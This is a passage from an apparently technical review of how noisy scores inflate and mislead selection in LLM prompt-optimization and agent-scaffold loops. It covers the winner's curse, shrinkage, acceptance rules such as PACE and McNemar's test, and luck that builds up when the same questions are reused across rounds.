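|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates once | 100 | 0.79 points |
| 14 candidates seven times | 98 | 1.13 points |
| Successive halving from 16 candidates | 88 | 1.29 points |
| 50 candidates once, then the best 5 ten more times | 100 | 1.33 points |
| 40 candidates once, the best 10 three more times, the best 3 ten more times | 100 | 1.42 points |

Without stages, a gain of 1.42 points would take about 240 evaluations. The first stage can be very noisy because it only has to keep some good candidates, not find the best one. Discarding more than half of the candidates at each stage also works well here. *Hyperband* (2016), a widely used method, keeps the best third by default. It runs successive halving several times with different numbers of starting candidates, which helps when the noise in the early scores is unknown.

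*Racing* replaces the fixed schedule with a statistical test. The loop tests all remaining candidates on the same additional problems and discards the clearly worse ones. If the scores are too close, it keeps all the candidates and tests them on more problems. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added both successive halving and racing to systems in which a language model writes algorithms for tasks such as planning routes between 100 cities. With equal budgets, the staged methods gave more consistent results across tasks, including on new problems, than any fixed number of problems per candidate.

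Candidates in these systems also serve as starting points for later ones, so scores guide the search as well as the final choice. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied these two uses separately for scaffolds, the programs that coordinate an agent's model calls and tools. Proposals improved little when the search received no scores, but when it received scores on a random subset of the questions, they were nearly as good as when it received scores on the full set. The final choice needed more precise scores, especially after a search with few or no scores.

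Luo and colleagues therefore scored the first ten candidates in each run on all 300 questions and the other 70 on only 60, which took 7,200 evaluations instead of 24,000. They mostly used the same 60 questions for every candidate, and chose questions on which the early candidates' results had differed. In tests on recorded runs, they ranked 73% of closely matched pairs correctly with shared informative questions, compared with 63% with random questions drawn separately for each candidate. After the search, they used successive halving to pick the final scaffold, reusing the scores already collected. The whole procedure took about half as many evaluations as full scoring and had a higher average result in most settings. Each setting had only three runs, so the saving is much better established than the improvement.

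Some budgets must also cover several independent runs. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) found that the best balance between more runs and longer runs depends on the search method, the task and the total budget. Predicting that balance without trying many combinations remains an open problem.

### Selection-set size in prompt optimization

Hu and Tang tested this advice on real loops. They varied the number of questions in the selection set and measured the improvement on 600 held-out questions. In their own loop, a Qwen model produced four rewrites of its instruction in each of 20 rounds. The tasks were TREC (classifying questions by the type of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages by intent), and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). They also tested two published prompt optimizers, MIPROv2 and GEPA.

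| Method and task | What changes with 256 questions | Held-out gain with 16 questions | Held-out gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop, TREC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 16 times the evaluations | 13.7 points | 24.2 points |
| Own loop, TREC, 7-billion-parameter model | 16 times the evaluations | 14.0 points | 20.4 points |
| Own loop, GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 16 times the evaluations | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
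| Own loop, Banking77, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 16 times the evaluations | −0.6 points | −0.5 points |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 times the evaluations | 5.8 points | 11.4 points |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 times the evaluations | −1.6 points | 0.1 points |
| GEPA, TREC | Same evaluations, 9 programs instead of 91 | 18.5 points | 19.0 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | Same evaluations, 9 programs instead of 91 | 3.7 points | 0.8 points |

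These are real gains. The gains measured on the loops' own selection sets were often far larger, especially with 16 questions. Only the GEPA rows compare ways of dividing a fixed budget. The other rows show what better measurement adds when the number of proposals stays the same.

MIPROv2 gives the clearest evidence, because it chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases. On TREC, the larger question set doubled the gain and did better in all five pairs of runs. The breeder's equation predicts a doubling if heritability with 16 questions was about 0.2 and the average instruction was about as good as the starting one. That heritability is plausible, since in Hu and Tang's own loops with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of a winner's lead over its rivals was real. On Banking77, the instructions barely differed, so there was little to gain from telling them apart.

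The equation also predicts the direction of the result for Hu and Tang's loops on TREC, but not its size. If half of a winner's lead is real with 16 questions, using 256 should raise each round's gain over the pool's average by 37%. The total gain rose by 46% with the larger model and 77% with the smaller one. A lower heritability would explain some of the difference between the predicted and observed increases. But for the smaller model, rewrites after the first round averaged 13.5 points below the incumbent. With a true spread of 7.1 points, even the best of four would usually be worse than the incumbent. The equation doesn't describe this situation, in which progress depends on recognizing the occasional rewrite that is better.

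The GSM8K results are harder to explain. The true spread within a round appeared to be 7.5 points, and later rewrites averaged only 2.3 points below the incumbent. If true values were normally distributed, picking the best of four perfectly would gain about 5 points in one round. Yet no version of the loop in the main study gained more than 3.1 points over all 20 rounds, averaged over eight runs. The larger set's advantage was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Part of the spread came from a few very bad rewrites. Repeated runs of the same instruction also changed up to 10% of the answers, so some of the apparent true spread was noise. The larger set could still have a moderate benefit. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rewrites, the loop lost 3.3 points on GSM8K with 16 questions and gained 3.6 with 256, though with only five runs of each.

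GEPA's results fit a flat optimum. With 16 questions, the best of 91 candidates has an intensity of 2.47, which is 66% higher than the 1.49 for the best of nine with 256 questions. The greater accuracy of 256 questions would exactly cancel this advantage if heritability with 16 questions were 0.32, which is within the range Hu and Tang measured. This calculation treats all the programs as one pool, but GEPA builds new programs from earlier ones, so a longer search can also improve the proposals. The budget also counted only evaluations, not calls to the larger model that GEPA used for revisions. GEPA made about 107 such calls per run with 16 questions and ten or fewer with 256, so counting them would favor 256 questions.

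Hu and Tang also tried different splits of 256 evaluations per round in their own loop, from 16 candidates on 16 questions each to one candidate on 256 questions. The results differed by no more than the variation between runs. In one comparison on TREC, eight candidates on 32 questions each gained 24.2 points and the other splits gained 14 to 17, but each split had only two runs.

GEPA's longer search with 16 questions also left good programs unused. After 1,000 evaluations on TREC, its pool contained a program that scored 4.9 points higher on held-out questions than the one it returned. With 256 questions, the difference was 0.2 points. Some of the 4.9-point gap is luck, because it was calculated from the highest of about a dozen held-out scores. But the gap suggests that searching with few questions and then testing the top few programs carefully would do better than either version of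 GEPA.

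## Correcting the winner's score and deciding whether to keep it

After a round of selection, someone has to judge how good the winner is and decide whether it should replace the incumbent. The winning score is a poor basis for both because the winner was chosen partly by luck.

### Why the winner's score is too high

In the running example, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates beats the pool's average by 7.9 points, and about 7.1 of those points are luck. Each individual score is unbiased, meaning that a candidate's errors would average out to zero if the loop evaluated it many times. But a candidate is more likely to win when its error is large and positive, so winners' errors average above zero, a bias called the *winner's curse*.

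Its size follows from the breeder's equation. The winner leads the pool's average by i × σ_score, and a fraction h² of that lead is real, so

overstatement = (1 − h²) × i × σ_score

This gives 1.6 points for two candidates, 4.4 for ten, 7.1 for 100 and 9.2 for 1,000. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's expected score by 5.4 points but its expected true value by only 0.5.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in business decisions, where a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. If three options are equally good, the chosen one will fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The shortfall shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best option 73% of the time and should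 still expect a shortfall of 0.54 standard deviations, according to a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

Picking the right candidate doesn't make its score accurate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats finding the best option and estimating its value as separate problems. A method for finding the best option limits the loss from a bad choice, but people also need an accurate estimate of the chosen option's value to justify deploying it.

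### Shrinking the score towards the average

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior distribution of true values, using Bayes' rule. In the running example, this is the regression from the breeder's equation:

expected true value = pool average + h² × (score − pool average)

If a winner scores 7.9 points above average, its corrected score is about 0.8 points above average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Its true value therefore probably lies between 1.1 points below average and 2.7 points above it.

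If the prior is right, this estimate needs no further correction for the number of candidates, because once the scores are known, which one was highest adds no information. An unshrunk estimate does need correcting, and averaging in more scores corrects it only partly. If someone evaluates the winner again, the new score will be about 0.8 points above average, but the mean of the old and new scores will be about 4.4, which is still far too high. Multiplying that mean by the heritability of two scores (0.18) gives 0.8, the same as using the new score alone.

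Shrinkage can change the ranking when some candidates have been tested more than others, but not when all scores are equally noisy. Suppose candidate A scored 5 points above average in one evaluation, and candidate B scored a mean of 3 points above it across ten. Their expected true values are 0.5 and 1.6 points above average, so B is the better choice.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about this method, objected that the corrected estimate is only as good as the prior, and that it isn't obvious which prior to use. A selection loop can choose a prior more easily than a manager with three projects can, because subtracting the noise variance from the variance of its candidates' scores gives an estimate of how much their true values vary. But that estimate is often rough. If someone took the variance of true values to be 2 instead of 1, they would calculate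 the winner's expected lead as 1.4 points instead of 0.8.

Statisticians have also developed ways to compute a winner's confidence interval without a prior. The usual 95% interval in the running example is the score plus or minus 5.9 points. It contains the true value 95% of the time for a candidate chosen in advance, but only about 21% of the time for the top scorer among 100. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews this problem and methods for handling it.

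One solution is to make the interval wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once, which means about 10.4 points either way with 100 candidates. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey call this a projection interval in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Another solution is to build the interval from the true values that are compatible with the winning score, given that it won. Such intervals can become extremely wide when the winner barely beats the runner-up, so *Inference on Winners* also proposes a hybrid that limits their width. In the simulations in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid intervals were narrower on average than those from a method by Zrnic and Fithian.

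Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, have since proposed another method that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It works even when candidates' errors are correlated, as they are when candidates answer the same questions. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of winner. They report shorter intervals than existing methods and nearly the same quality of selection, and they suggest applying the method to the top models on leaderboards. These intervals are suited to making claims about a winner without assuming anything about the pool. For deciding what to keep, the shrunken estimate is usually more useful because it uses information from the pool about typical candidates.

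### An error that all candidates share

A loop usually judges candidates by their measured gain over the incumbent. Hu and Tang model this gain as the sum of three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + the candidate's own error

The shared error arises because every candidate in a round faces the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those questions, all its challengers look better than they are. The heritability that shrinks the winner's lead over its rivals leaves this error out, because it doesn't change their ranking. With s for the spread of true gains and e_own for the standard deviation of the candidates' own errors, that heritability is

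s² ÷ (s² + e_own²)

The winner's overstatement then has the same form as before, plus the shared error. The shared error averages zero on fresh questions, but it can be large in any single round. If half of the noise variance in the running example were shared, the shared error would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

To test the model, Hu and Tang scored every rewritten instruction on 600 held-out questions. They repeatedly split the questions into two parts, picked each round's best rewrite on the first part, and measured its lead over its rivals on the second. When the first part had 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead on it remained on the second, depending on the language model and task.

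The low end is unsurprising where rewrites barely differ. On Banking77, the bank-message task, rewrites by the 7-billion-parameter model had a true spread of only 0.6 points. At the noise levels Hu and Tang measured across their runs, about 0.5% to 3% of a winner's lead on this task would be real with 16 questions, under the statistical model.

Shrinkage removed most of the average error in this test. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average. After Hu and Tang shrank them, using only what each loop could have estimated from its own results so far, the average was within 0.6 points of the true average lead.

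They then looked at ordinary loops that selected on only 16, 64 or 256 questions. This check needs one more step, because a loop records a gain only when it accepts a change, and acceptance is a form of selection even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a loop tests a change that is truly 3 points worse than the incumbent, with a noise standard deviation of 3 points. It will measure a gain about 16% of the time, and those gains will average 1.6 points, which overstates the true effect by 4.6 points.

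For changes accepted in the first round, the model allowed for this and used a prior from separate pilot runs. With 16 questions, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. The predicted and observed averages were 3.8 and 3.2 with 64 questions, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. Predictions for single settings were much less accurate. With 16 questions, the predicted overstatement on Banking77 was 7.0 points and the observed was 12.9. On TREC with the smaller model, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed was 1.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six accepted changes.

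### Reported gains and real gains

The overstatement can be much larger than the true improvement, especially when a loop starts from something that already works well. Hu and Tang gave the prompt optimizer GEPA a strong program from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue. They also ran their own loop, starting from a competent instruction. The next table compares the gain on the selection questions with the gain on 600 held-out questions.

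| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 points | 1.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Own loop, TREC | 14.8 points | −1.5 points | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Own loop, Banking77 | 11.7 points | 0.2 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |

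A gain of 25 points on 16 questions means four more right answers. GEPA could find a gain that size by luck because it had 114 programs to choose from on TREC and 80 on Banking77. The formula for the winner's curse predicts overstatements of 15.2 and 12.2 points for pools of those sizes, but the observed overstatements were 23.4 and 20.9 points. The formula probably falls short because GEPA builds new programs from earlier ones that had already done well on the same 16 questions. Overstatements this large would mislead someone watching GEPA's internal scores during a run, but they don't undermine its published results, which come from separate test sets.

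The simplest remedy is to score the starting and final candidates on questions the loop never used for selection. Hu and Tang compared this remedy with shrinkage in 151 runs that had 16 selection questions. The average true gain was 6.2 points.

| How the gain is estimated | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the selection questions | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
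| The same, with each accepted change shrunk | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 16 unused questions | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 unused questions | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 128 unused questions | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

Using 64 fresh questions cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points and required only a tenth more evaluations. Shrinkage required no extra evaluations and removed nearly all of the average error, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points in the averages for particular settings. It shrank the large, real early gains on TREC too much and the gains on Banking77 and GSM8K too little. Shrinking a winner's lead over its rivals can't remove an error they all share.

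An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average gain, so 64 questions are too few to establish whether one run made a modest improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that a few hundred questions would be needed. A small audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. In loops with 256 selection questions, scores on those questions had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an audit of 64 fresh questions, though the audit was still unbiased.

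### What a reported gain should describe

A fresh score for the final candidate shows how good that candidate is, but someone who plans to run the same optimizer on another problem needs to know how good the optimizer's results usually are. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two quantities and proposes SIREN, a method that estimates something closer to the second. SIREN starts with the shortlist of candidates left after a search and a separate pool of questions. It splits the questions in half at random, uses one half to weight the candidates, and uses the other half to score the weighted mixture. It then averages the results of ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

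Zhang and colleagues tested this with eleven open-weight models and two prompt-search methods on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Reporting the winner's score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. Most of this difference comes from the choice of reference rather than the winner's curse. The reference is the value for SIREN's own rule, which spreads the weight over the shortlist. With their settings, a candidate scoring 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a real winner should score above it.

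When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with fresh-data performance under that method's own rule, the errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a large winner's curse on that benchmark, but it does show that two honest reports can differ by several points because one describes the best candidate and the other a typical result.

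Another check is to run the whole evaluation twice on a model that hasn't changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this for self-training, where a model learns from its own answers. They tested an untrained model on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero in each run. The model seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of these changes came from how the server batches requests. Sending requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 answers left one apparent loss and no gains.

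Problems that a model never solves before training are especially prone to false gains, since a single lucky answer afterwards looks like a new ability. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model a second time, they found seven such "gains" among 25 unsolved problems. Requiring two right answers removed all seven in that comparison, but across all 110 possible comparisons between evaluations of untrained models, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as gains. Estimates of the false-gain rate are themselves noisy, and they needed about nine baseline evaluations to get a stable one.

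They pooled eleven baseline evaluations and tested each problem's success rate after training against the pooled rate. They found no gains when they applied this test to untrained models. Among 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, while self-training improved at most two. Self-training also caused some real losses. One method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on a larger set of problems, but the model stopped solving 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with about 8 apparent losses in an untrained model.

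The same control is easy to add to a selection loop by including an exact copy of the incumbent among the candidates and evaluating it again. Any gain the copy seems to make is noise. Few researchers use controls of this kind. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving AI and found controls such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance in 17. In a separate count, 17 studies had a rule for keeping changes that took noise into account.

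### How large a measured gain should be

Most loops use *greedy* acceptance, which keeps the best-scoring candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. This ignores how good proposals usually are. Suppose their true gains over the incumbent have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise in a measured gain has standard deviation e. Shrinking the measured gain towards μ gives

expected true gain = μ + h² × (measured gain − μ), where h² = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

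Accepting a change is worthwhile on average if this is above zero. Solving for the measured gain gives the threshold:

measured gain > −μ × e² ÷ s²

Suppose the average proposal is 1 point worse than the incumbent, with a true spread of 1 point and noise of 3 points. The threshold is then 1 × 3² ÷ 1² = 9 points. A candidate that measures 5 points better has an expected true gain of −1 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.4 points, so the loop should reject it.

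With a threshold this high, the loop rarely changes anything. If it scores 100 proposals once each, the best one exceeds the 9-point threshold in about 8% of rounds, and the average gain is less than 0.01 points per round. Greedy acceptance would do worse, losing about 0.2 points per round, but so small a gain is hardly worth 100 evaluations. Scoring ten proposals ten times each lowers the threshold to 0.9 points and raises the average gain to 0.23 points per round.

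A significance test sets the threshold to limit how often useless changes are accepted, rather than to maximize the average improvement. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of 1.645 × e, or 4.9 points here, regardless of how the proposals' true gains are distributed. That threshold is too lenient in this example, but it would be too strict if the average proposal were as good as the incumbent, because any positive measured gain would then imply a positive expected true gain.

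In Hu and Tang's pilot runs, the right threshold for accepting a rewrite changed greatly within a run. For the smaller model on TREC, first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction gained an average of 5.6 points, with a spread of 8.6. Later rewrites lost an average of 9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. If the noise is 8 points, which is plausible with 16 questions, the threshold for later rewrites is 12 points, or about two questions. For first rewrites it is −5 points, so the loop should accept a rewrite that scores slightly below the original.

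Error shared by all candidates complicates the calculation, because a whole round can look better than it is. The expected true gain then becomes

μ + h² × (measured gain − round average) + b × (round average − μ)

Here h² uses only the candidates' own errors, and b = s² ÷ (s² + e_own² + K × e_shared²) for a round of K candidates. If s is 1 and half of the noise variance of 9 is shared, b is 0.04 for four candidates. A round that averages 5 points better than usual then suggests a true improvement of only 0.2 points.

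### Four ways to be more careful

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several more cautious rules:

- **A fixed significance test.** McNemar's test counts only the questions on which the candidate and the incumbent differ. If the two were equally good, each would win about half of these. With no losses, a candidate needs five wins to pass at the 5% level.
- **PACE.** This sequential test, from ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate at each question where the two differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.
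- **Select-then-confirm.** The loop picks the best candidate on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- **A calibrated threshold.** The loop applies the formula for expected true gain, with μ and s taken from a pilot run in which every candidate was scored on many questions. It also requires a positive measured gain.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected value of PACE's stake never exceeds 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the loop checks. The loop can therefore stop early when the evidence is clear, whereas stopping early would invalidate an ordinary significance test. The guarantee applies to one candidate chosen before the test, not to a whole run, and it fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same questions. PACE also needs at least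 eight more wins than losses, which is hard to achieve with few questions, such as a set of 16.

ZayxShawn reports good results from small Qwen models that revised their instructions using 40 questions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it produced a large gain. Greedy loops accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. Loops with PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points, but PACE used 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy result varied so much across five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

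In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Depending on the model, 72% to 100% of these changes were useless or harmful, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points. Loops with PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and stayed at their starting scores.

### Why careful rules did not improve whole runs

Hu and Tang first tested the rules on single decisions, drawing fresh questions each time. The table shows the average change in held-out accuracy per decision.

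| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| McNemar's test, 5% level | +0.06 points | +0.49 points |
| PACE | +0.02 points | +0.43 points |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 points | +0.55 points |
| Calibrated threshold | +0.28 points | +0.66 points |
| Always choosing correctly | +1.40 points | +1.61 points |

The calibrated figures leave out GSM8K, which had no separate pilot run. With 16 questions, the calibrated threshold beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision in the settings that both rules covered. Theory predicts this advantage when most proposals are harmful.

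It disappeared in complete runs. Hu and Tang ran each rule eight times in four settings, with 20 rounds per run and the same 16 selection questions throughout. They had fixed the design and hypotheses in advance. They did not test PACE in this part of the study.

| Rule | TREC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | TREC, 7-billion-parameter model | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 points | 14.0 points | −0.6 points | 1.5 points |
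| McNemar's test, 5% level | 6.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | −2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Calibrated threshold | 12.4 points | 11.5 points | 0.5 points | −4.3 points |

On average across the four settings, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither rule is therefore likely to give a large benefit in loops like these.

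This is partly because rejecting good changes gave up a lot of accuracy. On TREC, greedy loops accepted 41 changes in 16 runs with 16 questions, and only seven of them lowered held-out accuracy. Loops that used McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so most of them kept their one-sentence starting instruction throughout.

The cautious rules were also not much better at separating good changes from harmful ones. In the single-decision tests with 16 questions, greedy acceptance kept a change in 44% of decisions and the calibrated threshold in only 8%, but nearly 60% of the accepted changes were harmful under both rules. The threshold avoided losses by accepting fewer changes, so it would forgo gains if the average accepted change were beneficial.

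Reusing the same questions may have made greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which acts as an implicit threshold for later candidates. The single-decision tests used fresh questions, so greedy acceptance lacked this protection there. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate its effect.

The calibrated rule also depends on knowing μ and s. It did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run. In an earlier experiment on TREC, a version that estimated μ and s from the loop's own history ended 6.2 points below greedy acceptance with 64 questions. The threshold is proportional to 1 ÷ s², so estimating s at half its true value quadruples the threshold.

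The results for PACE conflict with these less than they seem to. ZayxShawn's main experiments offered either one enormous improvement, which almost any rule would accept, or none worth having, so that rejecting everything lost nothing. Hu and Tang's TREC runs offered several moderate improvements, and caution there reduced the gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted improvement to about 18 points, PACE's average gain fell to 14 points, while greedy acceptance gained all 18. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, a strict test left the instruction unchanged and greedy acceptance lost 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. The larger loss that ZayxShawn saw in the smallest model did not recur in Hu and Tang's main study, which used larger models.

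The two studies also measure success differently. ZayxShawn counts accepting a change that makes no difference as a false acceptance, while the other study measures final accuracy, which such a change doesn't affect. Useless changes still make a prompt or program longer and harder to check. A strict rule makes sense when that is a serious problem or good proposals are rare. If good proposals are common and the final result matters most, the single-decision tests suggest putting the effort into measurement. With 128 questions instead of 16, greedy acceptance improved by 0.97 points per decision, and the gap between the best and worst rules shrank from 0.75 points to 0.23.

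## Reusing one evaluation over many rounds

Drawing new questions for each decision is a fair way to compare acceptance rules, but most loops score every round on the same questions, because good questions are scarce and reusing them keeps old scores comparable with new ones. The luck that helped one round's winner then stays in its score, which every later candidate has to beat.

### How luck builds up

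Suppose the loop in the running example draws ten new candidates from its pool each round and stores all the scores. After ten rounds, the incumbent is the top scorer among 100 candidates, just as if the loop had tested them all at once.

| Rounds of ten candidates | Incumbent's score, above the pool's average | Incumbent's true value, above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
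| 10 | 7.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 10.3 points | 1.0 points |

The scores in this loop's log would rise steadily, but nearly all of the gain would be luck. Real loops usually edit the current top-scoring candidate instead of drawing from a fixed pool, so their true values can rise further, but luck still accumulates in their scores for the same reason.

A lucky score also makes the incumbent harder to beat. The next table shows the chance that a single new candidate beats the incumbent held after ten rounds. For the last column, the loop scores both again with independent noise.

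| New candidate | Against the stored score | When the loop scores both again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better than the incumbent | 2% | 59% |
| 1 point worse than the incumbent | 0.3% | 41% |

Luck in the stored score blocks nearly all improvements of this size, but it blocks harmful changes even more reliably. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Whether it helps or hurts depends on how many of the proposals are good.

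How much luck remains in the incumbent's score also depends on whether the loop runs the incumbent again. If the loop stores the old score, all of the luck remains. Running the incumbent again on the same questions removes only the luck from sampled answers.

### Inflation in prompt-writing loops

Hu and Tang measured this in their 20-round greedy loops. They define *inflation* as the incumbent's score on the selection questions minus its held-out accuracy. The table shows average inflation after subtracting the starting instruction's inflation.

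| Selection questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

With 16 questions, an inflation of 13.6 points equals about two lucky answers. More than half of the inflation appeared in the first three rounds, and growth then slowed.

Lock-in may explain the slowdown. When the incumbent had already won on the same 16 questions, the measured gain of the next accepted change exceeded its true gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the statistical model implies for fresh questions. With 64 questions, the figures were 1.9 and 3.7. These results fit lock-in, but the size of the effect is unclear because new candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and may share some of its luck. Any shared luck cancels in the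 comparison, which would also reduce the overstatement.

It is also unclear whether lock-in made these loops miss real improvements. In runs with 256 selection questions, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with higher held-out accuracy fell only to 16%, so the loops may have been rejecting many good rewrites. But most of that 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of them may not have been better. The share ahead by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share that appeared to win.

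Hu and Tang reconstructed which program each run of the prompt optimizer GEPA would have returned if it had stopped earlier, which shows what a longer search on the same questions can add. These figures follow the same five runs per task, with 64 selection questions. One evaluation is one program's answer to one question.

| | 1,000 evaluations | 2,250 evaluations | 4,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
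| TREC, reported gain | 24.4 points | 26.6 points | 28.8 points |
| TREC, real gain | 19.3 points | 20.4 points | 21.6 points |
| Banking77, reported gain | 7.5 points | 11.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Banking77, real gain | 2.4 points | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |

On TREC, roughly half of the rise in the reported gain after the first 1,000 evaluations was real. On Banking77, the reported gain grew by 5.9 points over the same period, while the real gain grew by 0.5 points, an increase well within the margin of error.

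### Why new questions are not a simple remedy

Drawing new questions in every round stops luck from accumulating, but it also removes the protection that a lucky score gives the incumbent. Suppose all four candidates in each round are exactly 1 point worse than the incumbent, and their measured gains have independent noise of 3 points. At least one will appear better in 84% of rounds. A greedy loop will adopt it, so true performance falls by an average of 0.84 points per round, even though every accepted change looks like a gain.

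Hu and Tang tried new questions in one setting, TREC with 64 questions. Over three runs, the loops with new questions accepted 33 changes, 39% of which lowered held-out accuracy. Loops that kept the same questions accepted 16 changes, 25% of which lowered it. The final real gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones.

This fits the calculation, but there were only three runs, and the loops with new questions also produced fewer usable candidates per round (2.3 instead of 3.1). If the effect is real, a loop that draws new questions should also raise its acceptance threshold, because the incumbent's earlier luck no longer raises the threshold for it.

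### Gains that vanished on the same tasks

Repeated selection can inflate a score without any real gain. Zeng and colleagues revisited groups of eight earlier Terminal-Bench runs by two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a written skill. In those runs, each version of the prompt or skill attempted each of 18 validation tasks once. Each task was worth 5.6 points, so one lucky attempt could decide which version survived.

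By the end, the runs had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the group. The team then retested all 119 versions with eight attempts per task instead of one, and the average gains fell to between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

The second test used the same 18 tasks, so it removed most of the luck in individual attempts but not any advantage from versions that happened to suit those tasks. Luck in the attempts could explain essentially all of the recorded progress. On 53 held-out tasks, the best of the seven methods Zeng and colleagues studied gained only 1.0 point with one of these language models and 3.6 with the other.

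Runs that started from the same text also diverged, and by the last round the true success rates within a group had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points on the validation tasks. Zeng and colleagues compare this to an unguided random walk, with each round of noisy selection as a step. Such a walk spreads the runs out without improving their average, which is roughly what the researchers observed.

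Judging from the run records, lock-in seems to have hurt the single-attempt runs in the experiment that compared scoring each candidate once with scoring it 16 times. With one attempt per task, an ordinary skill would occasionally score as high as 80% and become the incumbent. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, and the run stalled within four rounds. With 16 attempts, the best final skill from 16 runs succeeded in 72.7% of attempts on the test tasks, compared with 64.8% for the best from single-attempt runs. The extra accuracy required 16 times as many validation attempts.

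### A fixed test that improved results

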